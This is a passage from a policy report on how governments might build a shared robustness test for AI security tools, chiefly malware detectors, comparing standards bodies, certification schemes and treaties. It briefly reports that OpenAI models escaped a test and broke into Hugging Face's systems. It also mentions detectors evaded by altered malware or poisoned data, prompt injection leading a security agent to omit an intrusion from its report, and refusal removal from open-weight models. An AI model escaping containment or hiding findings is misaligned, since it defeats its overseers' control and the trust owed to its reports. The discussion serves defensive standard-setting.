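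Burnham's evidence is about AI that attacks, while his guardrails are mostly about the companies that develop it. Neither covers whether the department's own security tools could be fooled. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) prints the exchange in which Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, asked how Britain would upgrade its defences against AI-enabled attacks and deal with AI that outruns efforts to keep it safe. A robustness standard for the tools that ministries buy would be one way to upgrade those defences.

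Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the Manchester summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments missing from the Paris Call, so a text agreed there would cover both. But it would need their agreement, and Washington has already explicitly rejected international control.

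A technical annex on how to report tests might get through that negotiation more easily than a promise to restrict AI development. No government would have to give up control over its companies, and every member buys security software. AISI can already run such tests on language models. To cover malware detectors, it would need help from the National Cyber Security Centre and from vendors, who would have to let other countries' laboratories attack their products and publish the results.

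## Which existing body could host a common standard?

If governments let one another's laboratories attack the detectors their companies sell, someone would still have to write the test, keep it up to date and decide who may run it. Several organisations already do similar work, and using one of them should be quicker than founding another. Five questions matter in choosing:

- Do rival powers, above all the United States and China, belong to it?
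- Do the people involved know how to attack AI systems?
- How fast can it finish a standard and revise it?
- Can it check whether products comply?
- Can it keep a dangerous finding secret, such as a reliable way past a detector on sale in thirty countries?

### ISO and the IEC

ISO and the IEC write AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42, where each country has one vote. SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). American and Chinese experts are both heavily involved in ISO and IEC work, so a test written there would not look like one side's project.

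ISO and the IEC don't choose their own subjects. They respond to proposals from members, so a government that wanted a test for malware detectors would have to act through its national standards body. The work then goes through several stages:

1. The proposer has to show that the standard is needed, fits the committee's remit and has the necessary resources, as the AI Standards Hub explains.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft, and committee members comment on it.
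3. ISO sends the draft to all its national members, who have three months to comment and vote.
4. The editors deal with the comments, and members normally vote again on a final draft.
5. ISO publishes the standard and usually revises it every five years.

Under ISO's voting rules, two-thirds of the committee's participating members must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. If all 39 members of SC 42 voted on the malware test and nobody else did, at least 26 would have to approve it, and ten votes against would defeat it. Washington or Beijing would therefore need nine other countries to vote with it to block the test, so each would have much less blocking power than in a process that works by consensus.

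An old ISO planning guide allows at most two years to develop a standard on the accelerated track and three on the default one. ISO/IEC 27090, the standard on threats to AI systems, took four. By then, vendors would probably have trained their detectors against any attacks named in the first draft. ISO could limit this problem by standardising only how to run and report the test, while another organisation kept the malware and attacks up to date.

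Most SC 42 delegates come from general standards organisations and know less about AI than staff at the testing institutes. They collect opinions from interested parties in their own countries, which gives large companies a chance to influence the result. ISO and the IEC charge for most of their standards, so a small ministry would have to pay to read the test that its suppliers claim to have passed. Neither organisation certifies products itself. ISO wants drafts to reach as many national stakeholders as possible, which helps to catch mistakes but means that a test could not include unpublished attacks.

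### The ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for digital technologies. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, such as companies and universities (Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General*, 2026). At its conference in Doha in November 2026, the 179 participating states agreed on priorities that include supporting international AI standards (IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, 2026). The United States and China both won seats on the council that governs the ITU between conferences (Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, 2026).

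This body includes more governments than any other candidate, but its reputation for technical work is weaker. Critics quoted in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* blame lax procedures for poor or politically motivated proposals, and some major American companies have stopped taking part. A robustness test needs those companies because they make many of the detectors.

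Workshops at an ITU summit in 2025 listed what stands in the way of common AI tests, and ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* summarises the results:

- Standards bodies define risk, control and evidence in vocabularies that only partly overlap, and translating between them is slow and error-prone.
- Laboratories run deeper safety tests than before, but their protocols seldom work together.
- Companies update models weekly, so annual certificates soon go stale.
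- Some groups audit continuously, but rarely share the data.

These gaps concerned AI in general, but malware detectors have them too. For example, two laboratories may calculate attack success rates with different denominators. Participants suggested merging existing terms into a single open glossary, which would fix that fairly easily. They also mentioned an initiative to link laboratories under a common protocol, so that a test run in Nairobi would be considered equally valid in New York.

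A working group on standards and conformity assessment wanted ITU platforms to host discussions before formal standardisation begins. It asked for technical reports on test environments, data and reproducibility, and for risk assessments that cover the overlap between AI and cybersecurity. This would be useful preparation, but the reporting could go on for a year and a half before anyone drafted a test. The ITU administers a binding treaty on radio frequencies, with a board that hears disputes, but it has no comparable power over AI products.

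### ETSI

ETSI finished its AI security standard in about ten months, starting from the British code. European national standards organisations voted to approve it, so neither the United States nor China had a national vote.

Countries outside Europe can still take part in ETSI's work and use its standards. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) lists three Australian government bodies among ETSI's members, including the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Since March 2026, Australia has required makers of smart devices to meet security standards based on an earlier ETSI document. Australian lawmakers wrote these requirements into their own rules without needing a treaty, and another country could do the same with an ETSI test for malware detectors.

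ETSI would have to rely on those countries to check compliance. Its AI security committee would also need people who attack detectors professionally, since its existing standard leaves the choice of tests to vendors. ETSI publishes its standards free of charge, which suits a test method but not a collection of working attacks.

### The case for building on existing bodies

In *Time to Act*, an article for the national security website Lawfare, Wallin and Reddie (2023) argue that governments should build AI assurance on existing standards bodies. Assurance here means justified confidence that an AI system behaves as intended. They worry mainly about military uses. An AI system that misreads a radar signal or launches a missile by accident could start a war, so even enemies have a reason to want each other's systems well tested.

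The argument depends on separating a system's safety from its performance. A laboratory can explain how it tests a system without revealing how it built it, and AI companies already publish safety research while guarding their training data. Test methods also carry over between fields, because the neural networks in a medical device and an intelligence tool have a similar structure. Rivals could therefore agree on test methods without helping each other build better weapons.

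Adversaries have shared technical information before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange geological data about their nuclear test sites under a 1974 treaty that limited the size of tests, and a later missile treaty included data exchanges every six months. Wallin and Reddie are sceptical of a new AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though they like the IAEA's system for sending urgent notifications during accidents. They prefer SC 42, where scientists and engineers already hold technical discussions. They warn that the ITU's "one country, one vote" rule could considerably change what gets discussed there.

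The separation is harder to keep in security AI, because a laboratory that explained its best way past a malware detector would be giving others a usable attack. Test methods may also transfer poorly, as attempts to borrow them from image recognition showed. The case for a shared reporting format is therefore stronger than the case for a shared set of attacks.

### Should the testing institutes write the standard?

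*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that government testing institutes contribute to international standards because they combine technical knowledge with official standing. It compares three groups of countries that could do this. One is the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, ten countries and the EU, a group fairly close to the United States politically.

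| Who would write the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through ISO and the IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

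The ratings are judgments and concern advanced models rather than security AI, but they still describe the choice well. A small group of allies could write a good malware test quickly, but China would probably ignore it. The paper suggests that allies could write a standard first and submit it to SC 42 later, which would combine the allies' speed with SC 42's legitimacy.

Some of this has happened in a looser form. The Network, which resembles the group of Seoul signatories, published guidance on automated tests in July 2026, but as its own document rather than a formal standard. The plan by the United States and China to exchange methods of testing models is a small step towards the second arrangement. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, so at least one institute is moving closer to the role the paper described.

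The institutes know more about attacking language models than any standards committee does, which would help with security agents, but they have shown much less skill with malware detectors. They can handle secrets, since CAISI already tests models in classified settings. Most can only publish results and advise, so a vendor with a poor score could keep selling its product unless a regulator stepped in.

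### How Common Criteria certificates cross borders

Some countries already recognise foreign security certificates under Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products that is also published as ISO/IEC 15408. The vendor writes a Security Target, which states what the product protects, against which threats and in what configuration. A licensed laboratory checks those claims, and a national scheme reviews the work and issues a certificate. Countries that have signed the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the certificate, according to the Common Criteria website.

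The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). About half ran schemes that issue certificates. The others, including Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus, which joined that summer, accept certificates from abroad, an inexpensive way for a country without laboratories to get evidence about products. China is not a participant.

Evaluators examine a product at one of seven assurance levels, with higher levels being more thorough. Other countries normally recognise the result only up to level 2, so if a German laboratory evaluated a firewall at level 4, Japan would treat the certificate as level 2. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, recognition can reach level 4 if the product was evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that an international group writes for one type of product.

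The limit makes sense because more thorough evaluations depend more on the evaluators' judgment and skill. At the low levels, a laboratory mostly checks documents and runs tests that another laboratory could repeat. At higher levels, evaluators study the design and code and try harder to break in. A foreign government can't easily check that work without seeing the vendor's confidential material. A profile reduces the problem by fixing in advance what evaluators must do. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* gives comparable and reproducible results as a reason for writing profiles. It also sets the goal of raising security without making products much more expensive or slower to reach the market.

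Countries that trust each other more can recognise deeper evaluations. Biometric Update's *MK Smart, Aventra gain high-assurance certifications for digital identity markets* describes a Vietnamese company whose smart card software received a level 5 certificate with extra requirements. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre confirmed the certificate, and members of SOG-IS, a smaller European agreement, recognise it. A robustness test with skilled, adaptive attackers would resemble these deeper evaluations, so it would face the same limit on recognition unless countries wrote a detailed profile together.

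Buyers often think a security certificate covers more than it does. In Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University describes a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that its network connection was trustworthy, so laboratories had probably never tested that connection. A malware detector's certificate could likewise leave out the detector's ability to catch malware. Bakhtina's team also found that, excluding smart cards, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities they matched to certified products became public after certification. Products certified at higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but not noticeably fewer.

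Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, though it still accepts them. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that few British buyers and developers wanted it. Britain now offers AISI's expertise to the world, but it would need another participant to issue Common Criteria certificates or would have to restart its own scheme.

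### Fake fingers and deep learning

Common Criteria already has a precedent for testing whether a trained system can be fooled. An international group wrote a profile for the biometric systems that unlock devices, together with "toolboxes" of attacks on face, eye, vein and fingerprint recognition, such as holding a photograph up to a camera or pressing a fake finger on a sensor. The group published the toolboxes in draft for outside comment. Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* lists the biometric module among those whose evaluations countries mutually recognise, though only at level 1.

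A malware toolbox would be harder to publish, because a fake finger works on one phone at a time while a disguised file can go to a million computers. The group could publish the techniques and give the altered files only to licensed laboratories.

Specialists are now trying to adapt Common Criteria to AI. Eight national standards bodies backed ISO/IEC project 25959, on rating attacks against deep-learning systems, according to *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology*, a 2026 talk at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome. Common Criteria evaluators already rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. For a malware detector, access could mean the number of queries, and knowledge could mean whether the attacker has a copy of the model. Rating attacks this way would give laboratories a common scale for threat models, which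 is much of what a robustness standard needs. But because the project covers deep learning, detectors built from decision trees may fall outside it.

Another talk, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), proposed a modular profile for machine-learning systems of any kind. Panel organisers at the same conference warned that current evaluation methods might not fully capture the security of AI systems (ICCC's *Panel Discussion*). The project and the proposal are attempts to close that gap, and neither is specifically about AI used for security.

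### How malware testers police themselves

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit founded in 2008, is the only candidate devoted to testing malware protection. It had more than 60 member organisations in 2022, according to a member's announcement (ReasonLabs). Members include security vendors and testing laboratories, and academics and reviewers may also join.

AMTSO's rules cover the fairness of a test, and the tester decides how difficult it is. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires a laboratory to notify vendors at least five business days ahead and describe the test's purpose, method and scoring, and the origin of its malware samples. The laboratory must treat all products equally, so it can't show the samples to one vendor early. A vendor can ask to stay out of the test, but the laboratory may refuse unless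 its plan allows vendors to opt out.

Vendors that become "participants" must disclose any product features that treat tests differently, and any important difference between the tested product and the one customers get. AMTSO calls a specially tuned version a "golden sample". Participants must also sign a statement confirming their disclosures and answer the laboratory's questions within five business days. In return, they may audit the configuration of their product and publish comments on the results. In a test of eight products published in August 2026, only two vendors chose participant status (AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026)). The duties may explain why other vendors prefer to stay passive.

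AMTSO confirms that a test followed its rules, but it explicitly doesn't guarantee accurate results or endorse any product. A laboratory could follow every rule while using only unaltered malware. Testers should also choose samples that they can give to vendors for checking, or supply enough evidence for vendors to fix the weakness. This is fair to vendors and helps customers, but testers would be giving vendors the altered files after each round, making the next round easier to pass.

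AMTSO revises its rules quickly because it reviews the standard on a rolling six-month schedule (AMTSO). It has also brought together companies whose governments distrust each other. The group that worked on the 2019 edition included people from the Russian company Kaspersky and from American rivals such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

Ten of the 15 members on the same list worked for security vendors and two for laboratories that test their products, which is why critics object. In September 2018 the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, accusing them of breaking competition law. It said that vendors were conspiring to avoid independent tests and were using AMTSO's draft standard against tests that showed their products performing badly.

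AMTSO replied that American law protects standards bodies from the strictest kind of competition claim. That protection requires a balance of interests, and AMTSO had admitted that vendors outnumbered testers. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice asked the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified. It pointed out that requiring, for example, 70% of the votes does little to ensure balance if one group holds nearly all the votes.

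The suit failed for other reasons. The judge found that NSS Labs hadn't shown that the market was harmed or that ESET and AMTSO had joined a conspiracy, and NSS Labs dropped the case instead of amending it, as TechTarget reported. ESET had argued that it voted against the standard and had no seat on the group that wrote it (MLex's *Cybersecurity testing standards under antitrust scrutiny at Justice Department*). Testers also make mistakes. In a settlement with CrowdStrike, NSS Labs withdrew earlier test results and admitted they were incomplete.

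Vendors should have a say in a robustness standard, because they can spot a faulty sample or a badly configured product. But they shouldn't be able to outvote the laboratories on which attacks to use, since each vendor gains from leaving out the attacks that beat its own detector.

### From a written method to a recognised certificate

Common Criteria has the machinery for certificates and AMTSO has the experience with malware. A test for the detector sold in thirty countries could use both:

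1. Several governments ask an international technical community to write a profile for malware detectors. Such groups can be quite mixed. The iTC for Application Software drew on industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and universities.
2. The community sets the threat model. It might allow 500 queries per file and no copy of the model, require that altered malware still works, and fix the false-positive rate at 1%.
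3. It publishes instructions for laboratories and assembles a toolbox of attacks, keeping the altered files confidential. Participating governments approve the profile.
4. National accreditation bodies check the laboratories. In Europe this has begun for other AI products. The testing company DEKRA (2026) announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric AI under the AI Act. For malware, a laboratory might also have to show that it can beat a detector known to be weak.
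5. The vendor states its claim in a Security Target, such as "catches at least 85% of altered malware under this profile", and names the exact version.
6. The laboratory gets the product through ordinary sales channels, to avoid a golden sample, and attacks it with the toolbox. It then spends a fixed number of days on adaptive attacks.
7. A national scheme reviews the report and issues a certificate that shows the claim and the threat model.
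8. The other participants accept the certificate. A country that requires 90% can still refuse the product without repeating the test.

Writing the profile would probably take longest. The group for printers and scanners published its first draft in September 2021 and its finished profile 13 months later. The group for dedicated security components, such as chips that store keys, took almost four years to go from its first public document to version 1.0. A profile for malware detectors would probably take a length of time between those two, because researchers already have attacks and benchmarks but governments would argue over the secret files.

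The results of the adaptive attacks would be the hardest part of a certificate to recognise abroad. Two laboratories could spend the same ten days on one detector and get different results because one had better attackers. The profile could require only a minimum effort on these attacks and base the certified figure on the toolbox alone, but the figure would overstate how well the detector resists a determined attacker. Participants could instead send the same detector to every laboratory once a year and stop recognising certificates from those that found far fewer weaknesses than the others.

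A Common Criteria certificate covers a fixed version of a product and stays on the main list for five years. That is too long for a detector that its vendor often retrains, so the profile would need quick tests after updates and a much earlier expiry date.

China would remain outside the arrangement, but it could still influence the test method. Common Criteria is an ISO/IEC standard, so the community could submit its method to ISO/IEC, where Chinese experts could comment and vote on it. A Chinese laboratory could then run the same test as a German one, even if neither government accepted the other's certificates.

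### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Rival powers | Skill in attacking AI | Speed | Checking compliance | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and the IEC | United States and China both take part | Low among SC 42 delegates; a specialist project on rating attacks has begun | Two to four years | Leave certification to others | Poor, because drafts circulate widely |
| ITU | Both belong and have council seats | Unproven | Still at the stage of dialogue and reports | No power over AI products | Difficult with 194 member states |
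| ETSI | Neither has a national vote on a European standard | Some, but its AI standard names no attack method | About ten months with a text ready | Depends on countries that adopt its standards | Suited to public methods only |
| Testing institutes | United States but not China | High for language models, little shown for malware detectors | Months for guidance | Can test and publish, but not ban | Good, mostly among allies |
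| Common Criteria | United States but not China | Strong on ordinary products, still developing for AI | One to four years per profile | Strongest, with licensed laboratories and recognised certificates | Fairly good, since national security agencies run some schemes |
| AMTSO | Companies from rival countries, without their governments | Strong on malware, but its rules don't require altered files | Reviews its rules every six months | Checks whether tests are fair, not whether products are good | Protects vendors' confidential information, but expects testers to share samples or evidence |

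## Is a new body or a binding agreement needed?

No existing body has everything a common test for security AI would need, so some authors want a new institution and others want a binding treaty between governments. Most of these authors are worried about AI that attacks or escapes control, so their arguments don't necessarily apply to malware detectors.

### A consortium without a design

The proposal most directly about AI in cybersecurity is also the vaguest. In *Securing the AI Frontier*, Vikram Kulothungan of Capitol Technology University calls for a global consortium of governments, industry leaders and researchers to harmonise rules, share intelligence and address jurisdiction. Questions of jurisdiction would arise, for example, if a detector built in one country failed in another because someone in a third had poisoned its training data.

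Kulothungan describes the consortium in only a few sentences and doesn't explain which governments would join, whether companies would vote, who would pay, what it could order anyone to do, or how it would test a detector. A consortium that could only advise would resemble the Network with companies added. One that could overrule national regulators would need a treaty. One that vendors dominated would have AMTSO's problem of vendors outnumbering testers.

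The paper also overstates how much European law a consortium would have to harmonise. It assumes that the EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on cybersecurity tools in critical infrastructure, but the Act mostly excludes these tools.

Two of the paper's other ideas would give a consortium specific tasks. One is a recorder for AI decisions, like an aircraft's flight recorder. If a security agent left an intrusion out of its report, investigators could use the recorder to check whether a prompt injection was responsible, and a common format would let investigators in any member country read the record. The other is federated learning, which trains one model on several organisations' data without moving the data. Members could build a shared detector without handing over malware, although a member could poison its own contribution and the others would find that hard to spot.

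China has made more progress toward a new body, though not one for cybersecurity. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, tentatively based in Shanghai. It could host a robustness test that Chinese laboratories accept, but the United States would probably stay out, and a vendor selling in many countries might then need two separate test reports.

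### Cyber diplomacy as a model

The Paris Peace Forum, which brings governments, companies and civil society together, published *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), which argues for building on what governments have already agreed about cyberspace. Rice and Lindsey Curtet write mainly about attackers' use of AI. They think cyber policy is a closer model for AI than aviation, chemical or nuclear rules, because it deals with equally fast innovation and similar infrastructure.

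Over two decades of cyber diplomacy, UN members have accepted that international law applies in cyberspace and agreed 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour. The 68 members of the International Counter Ransomware Initiative help one another during attacks, and INTERPOL has sent more than 800 reports on cybercrime to police in over 150 countries. But UN negotiations are slow, governments struggle to prioritise threats, rules overlap without common definitions, and there is little enforcement. The practical successes came mostly from groups with a narrow job, which is a reason to prefer a small group of testing laboratories to a general AI forum.

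Rice and Lindsey Curtet propose five steps for deciding whether a new risk needs a new framework. They designed the steps for attacks that use AI, but the steps also work for malware altered to evade a detector:

1. Does an existing framework cover the risk? In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act covers malware detectors.
2. Do its measures deal with the whole risk? No, because none of the essential requirements mentions evasion.
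3. Could governments close the gap by adapting it? Probably, with a harmonised standard that includes a robustness test, or with a Common Criteria profile.
4. How do the costs compare? A profile takes one to four years. A new organisation would need members, staff and money before it could start on the same work.
5. Should governments adapt or start afresh? For detectors on sale, adapting looks cheaper and faster.

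The paper's general preference for adapting existing rules depends on its February 2025 judgment that AI was unlikely to change the nature of cyber risks in the short term. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Rules written for human attackers fit that case badly, and Rice and Lindsey Curtet had themselves warned that autonomous agents would make responsibility harder to establish. The change matters less for a detector, which has to catch a disguised file whether a person or a model wrote it.

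A survey of 50 people from 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, found support for both a new global forum for AI risks and the expansion of existing ones, so it doesn't settle whether a new body is needed. Microsoft, Trend Micro and WithSecure, which sell security products, helped fund the work and may prefer rules they already know how to meet.

### Models that nobody can recall

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains that this defeats most safeguards because, after release, the developer can't limit queries, watch for misuse or stop someone retraining the model to remove its refusals. The paper's main example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, scored over 90% on a test of offensive cyber knowledge. The test was multiple-choice, so it didn't measure whether the model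 could carry out an attack.

De Gregorio proposes four kinds of international cooperation: rapid sharing of intelligence about AI-driven attacks, common evaluations of models' offensive abilities, joint research, and norms against using AI for malicious cyber operations. The intelligence could pass through ENISA, the American agency CISA and NATO's cyber defence centre. Vendors of AI security tools could then retrain their detectors on samples from the first country that criminals attack.

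De Gregorio admits that norms would be hard to enforce. The paper's proposal is to restrict particular dangerous abilities instead of whole models, for example by releasing most of a model openly and requiring a licence for the rest, though De Gregorio concedes that this is technically challenging. Developers lose control of open models once they release them, so any treaty on dangerous ones must take effect before then.

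### The red lines and their deadline

In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French group CeSIA and The Future Society, asked governments for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed. They include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but not the companies' chief executives, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

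The campaign endorses no particular red line, but one of its examples is a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack and disrupt critical infrastructure. At a minimum, the ban would cover three abilities:

- large-scale attacks that trick people into giving up passwords, if novices can run them
- complete attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure without human help
- finding and exploiting unknown software flaws consistently faster than defenders can patch them

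All three concern AI that attacks. The third would be awkward to enforce because it depends on the defenders as well as the model. A model might cross the line if hospitals took a month to install patches but not if they took a day, so good security AI could make a prohibited model legal. Someone would have to measure how fast defenders respond, and governments would argue over whose defenders to count.

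The campaign expects a treaty to set common rules, national regulators to license and audit advanced systems, and an independent technical body to check compliance. It suggests the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, as a model for that body and sees a role for the Network.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have no such agreement. The closest they have come is the non-binding call that Finland and Norway led in September. When the Security Council discussed AI risks that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for common standards for testing models, stronger verification and international incident reporting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The White House adviser Michael Kratsios took the other side, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according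 to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that countries needed an international framework for AI risks with independent oversight. He gave them a year to establish it, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

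Talks on autonomous weapons suggest that even a year is optimistic. Two days before the Bridgetown summit, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding limits. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that this was the 14th year of discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but all members had to agree, and the United States, Israel and Russia objected.

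### How past agreements checked compliance

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare five security arrangements for technologies with both peaceful and military uses.

| Arrangement | How members check compliance | A case of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors visit nuclear sites and report violations to the UN Security Council | An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002; sanctions and a 2015 deal followed, and the US left the deal in 2018 |
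| START treaties between Washington and Moscow | On-site inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine inspections, plus short-notice ones that a member can't refuse | Syria kept using chemical weapons, and Russian vetoes protected it in the Security Council |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Members exchange information, without inspections | Russia blocked updates to the list of controlled goods, and members have no procedure for expelling it |
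| Biological Weapons Convention | Members report on themselves, without inspections | A Soviet programme with over 50,000 staff stayed secret until defectors revealed it |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification. Their cases support this, but less clearly than they suggest. An opposition group revealed Iran's programme before inspectors confirmed the breach, and defectors exposed the Soviet programme. A treaty on AI might depend as much on protecting people who report cheating as on inspectors.

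The second difficulty is secrecy. According to the paper, the United States rejected a verification plan for biological weapons in 2001 both because inspections might have exposed confidential business information and because cheaters could still have hidden work in undeclared laboratories. An agreement about attack tools would face both problems, since a team needs only ordinary computers to design disguised malware.

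Successful agreements also offer members something in return. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons trains specialists and emergency responders. A scheme for security AI could offer poorer members free test reports and training. Some of the institutions for this already exist. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) counts 27 centres of excellence in a UN-supported network for building AI skills, and Guterres has proposed a fund for such work.

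Thirteen of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the United States and China might want a similar arrangement for AI. Treaties have also struggled to keep up with new technology, and evasion methods change much faster than missiles do.

### What could anyone verify here?

Whether an agreement needs inspectors depends on what it covers.

| What an agreement might cover | Who can check it | What gets in the way |
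|---|---|---|
| A malware detector on sale | Anyone who buys it | The vendor may have changed the product by the time results appear |
| An open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | The finding comes too late to recall the copies |
| An unreleased model | Evaluators whom the developer lets in | The developer may show them a different version |
| A military or intelligence system | Normally only its owner | An inspector would learn how to defeat it |
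| A promise not to poison other countries' data | Investigators, after the damage | Tracing the culprit |

Checking a detector would cost far less than inspecting a missile factory. Suppose a vendor's product is certified as catching 85% of altered malware under the common test, but the real figure is 75%. A foreign laboratory that buys the product and tests it on 300 independently altered files should see it catch about 225, not the 255 expected from the certificate. If the claim were true, chance would rarely move the count by more than about 12 files, so the result would expose the false claim. The laboratory could do this without anyone's permission, but it would need the exact version that was certified and attacks equivalent to those used to certify it.

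Evaluators depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model. Tanner and colleagues explain that the American order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. An international inspector would need much more, perhaps including access to code and data centres, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show which model a data centre is running. Wasil and colleagues mention a more speculative method, in which special hardware would alert an international authority when it detected unauthorised code.

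Military systems are harder still. If an army used a commercial detector, others could buy and test it. But an army would be very unlikely to let a rival test a detector it had built for itself, because the rival might find a working way into its network.

### Binding rules or voluntary standards?

A binding agreement would cover vendors of weak detectors, who have the most reason to stay out of voluntary schemes and can still sell to buyers who lack the staff to test them. If thirty countries agreed by treaty to refuse untested detectors, a vendor could no longer avoid testing by choosing where to sell. The treaty wouldn't need every great power to join. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which was created even though the largest military powers stayed out.

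Countries can require outside assessment without a treaty, as the EU will for intrusion detectors from December 2027. If other countries passed similar laws and used the same test, they would get most of a treaty's benefit, and each could still change its own pass mark. A treaty would help small countries most, because a large vendor might ignore their separate demands. But writing the test itself into the treaty would be dangerous. Every decision in the Wassenaar Arrangement needs consensus, so Russia could block updates, and a similar veto over a list of attacks would leave the test out of date.

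Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that there is less reason to cheat on a shared test method than on a weapons ban. A country may gain from secretly keeping chemical weapons, but a laboratory gains little from secretly using a different malware test, because its reports would then be useless abroad. Once enough buyers ask for the common format, vendors have a commercial reason to use it, and nobody needs to inspect them. Voluntary cooperation is also the only kind that Washington currently accepts. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Kratsios wanted countries to develop their own expertise and share best practices.

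This argument works for the format of a test but not for conduct between states. A government can endorse a norm against poisoning other countries' data and keep doing it, since a poisoned detector gives its spies a way in. Rice and Lindsey Curtet report that slow progress in carrying out the existing cyber norms led Guterres to propose an independent accountability mechanism in 2023. A binding treaty would not be enough either. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a biological weapons programme anyway. Without a way to trace poisoned data to its source, a treaty would increase the political damage from getting caught but not the chance of it.

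## What else stands in the way, and what answers have been offered?

Identical laws alone would not produce a common robustness test. A thorough test reveals how to beat the product, and the governments with the most skilled attackers are rivals. Attack methods also change faster than standards committees can respond, and the testing needs funding.

### A good test produces working attacks

A laboratory that properly tests the malware detector sold in thirty countries ends up with files that get past it. The vendor needs those files to fix the weakness, but anyone else who obtained them could use them in all thirty countries.

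A case in December 2026 showed how companies and governments handle such knowledge, although it concerned AI that finds flaws in encryption, not security AI. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses don't affect the newest American encryption standards, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

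Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had found the flaw to the US National Security Agency (NSA). British companies therefore had to plan without knowing which of their systems were weak. Countries without such channels presumably knew only what the press had reported.

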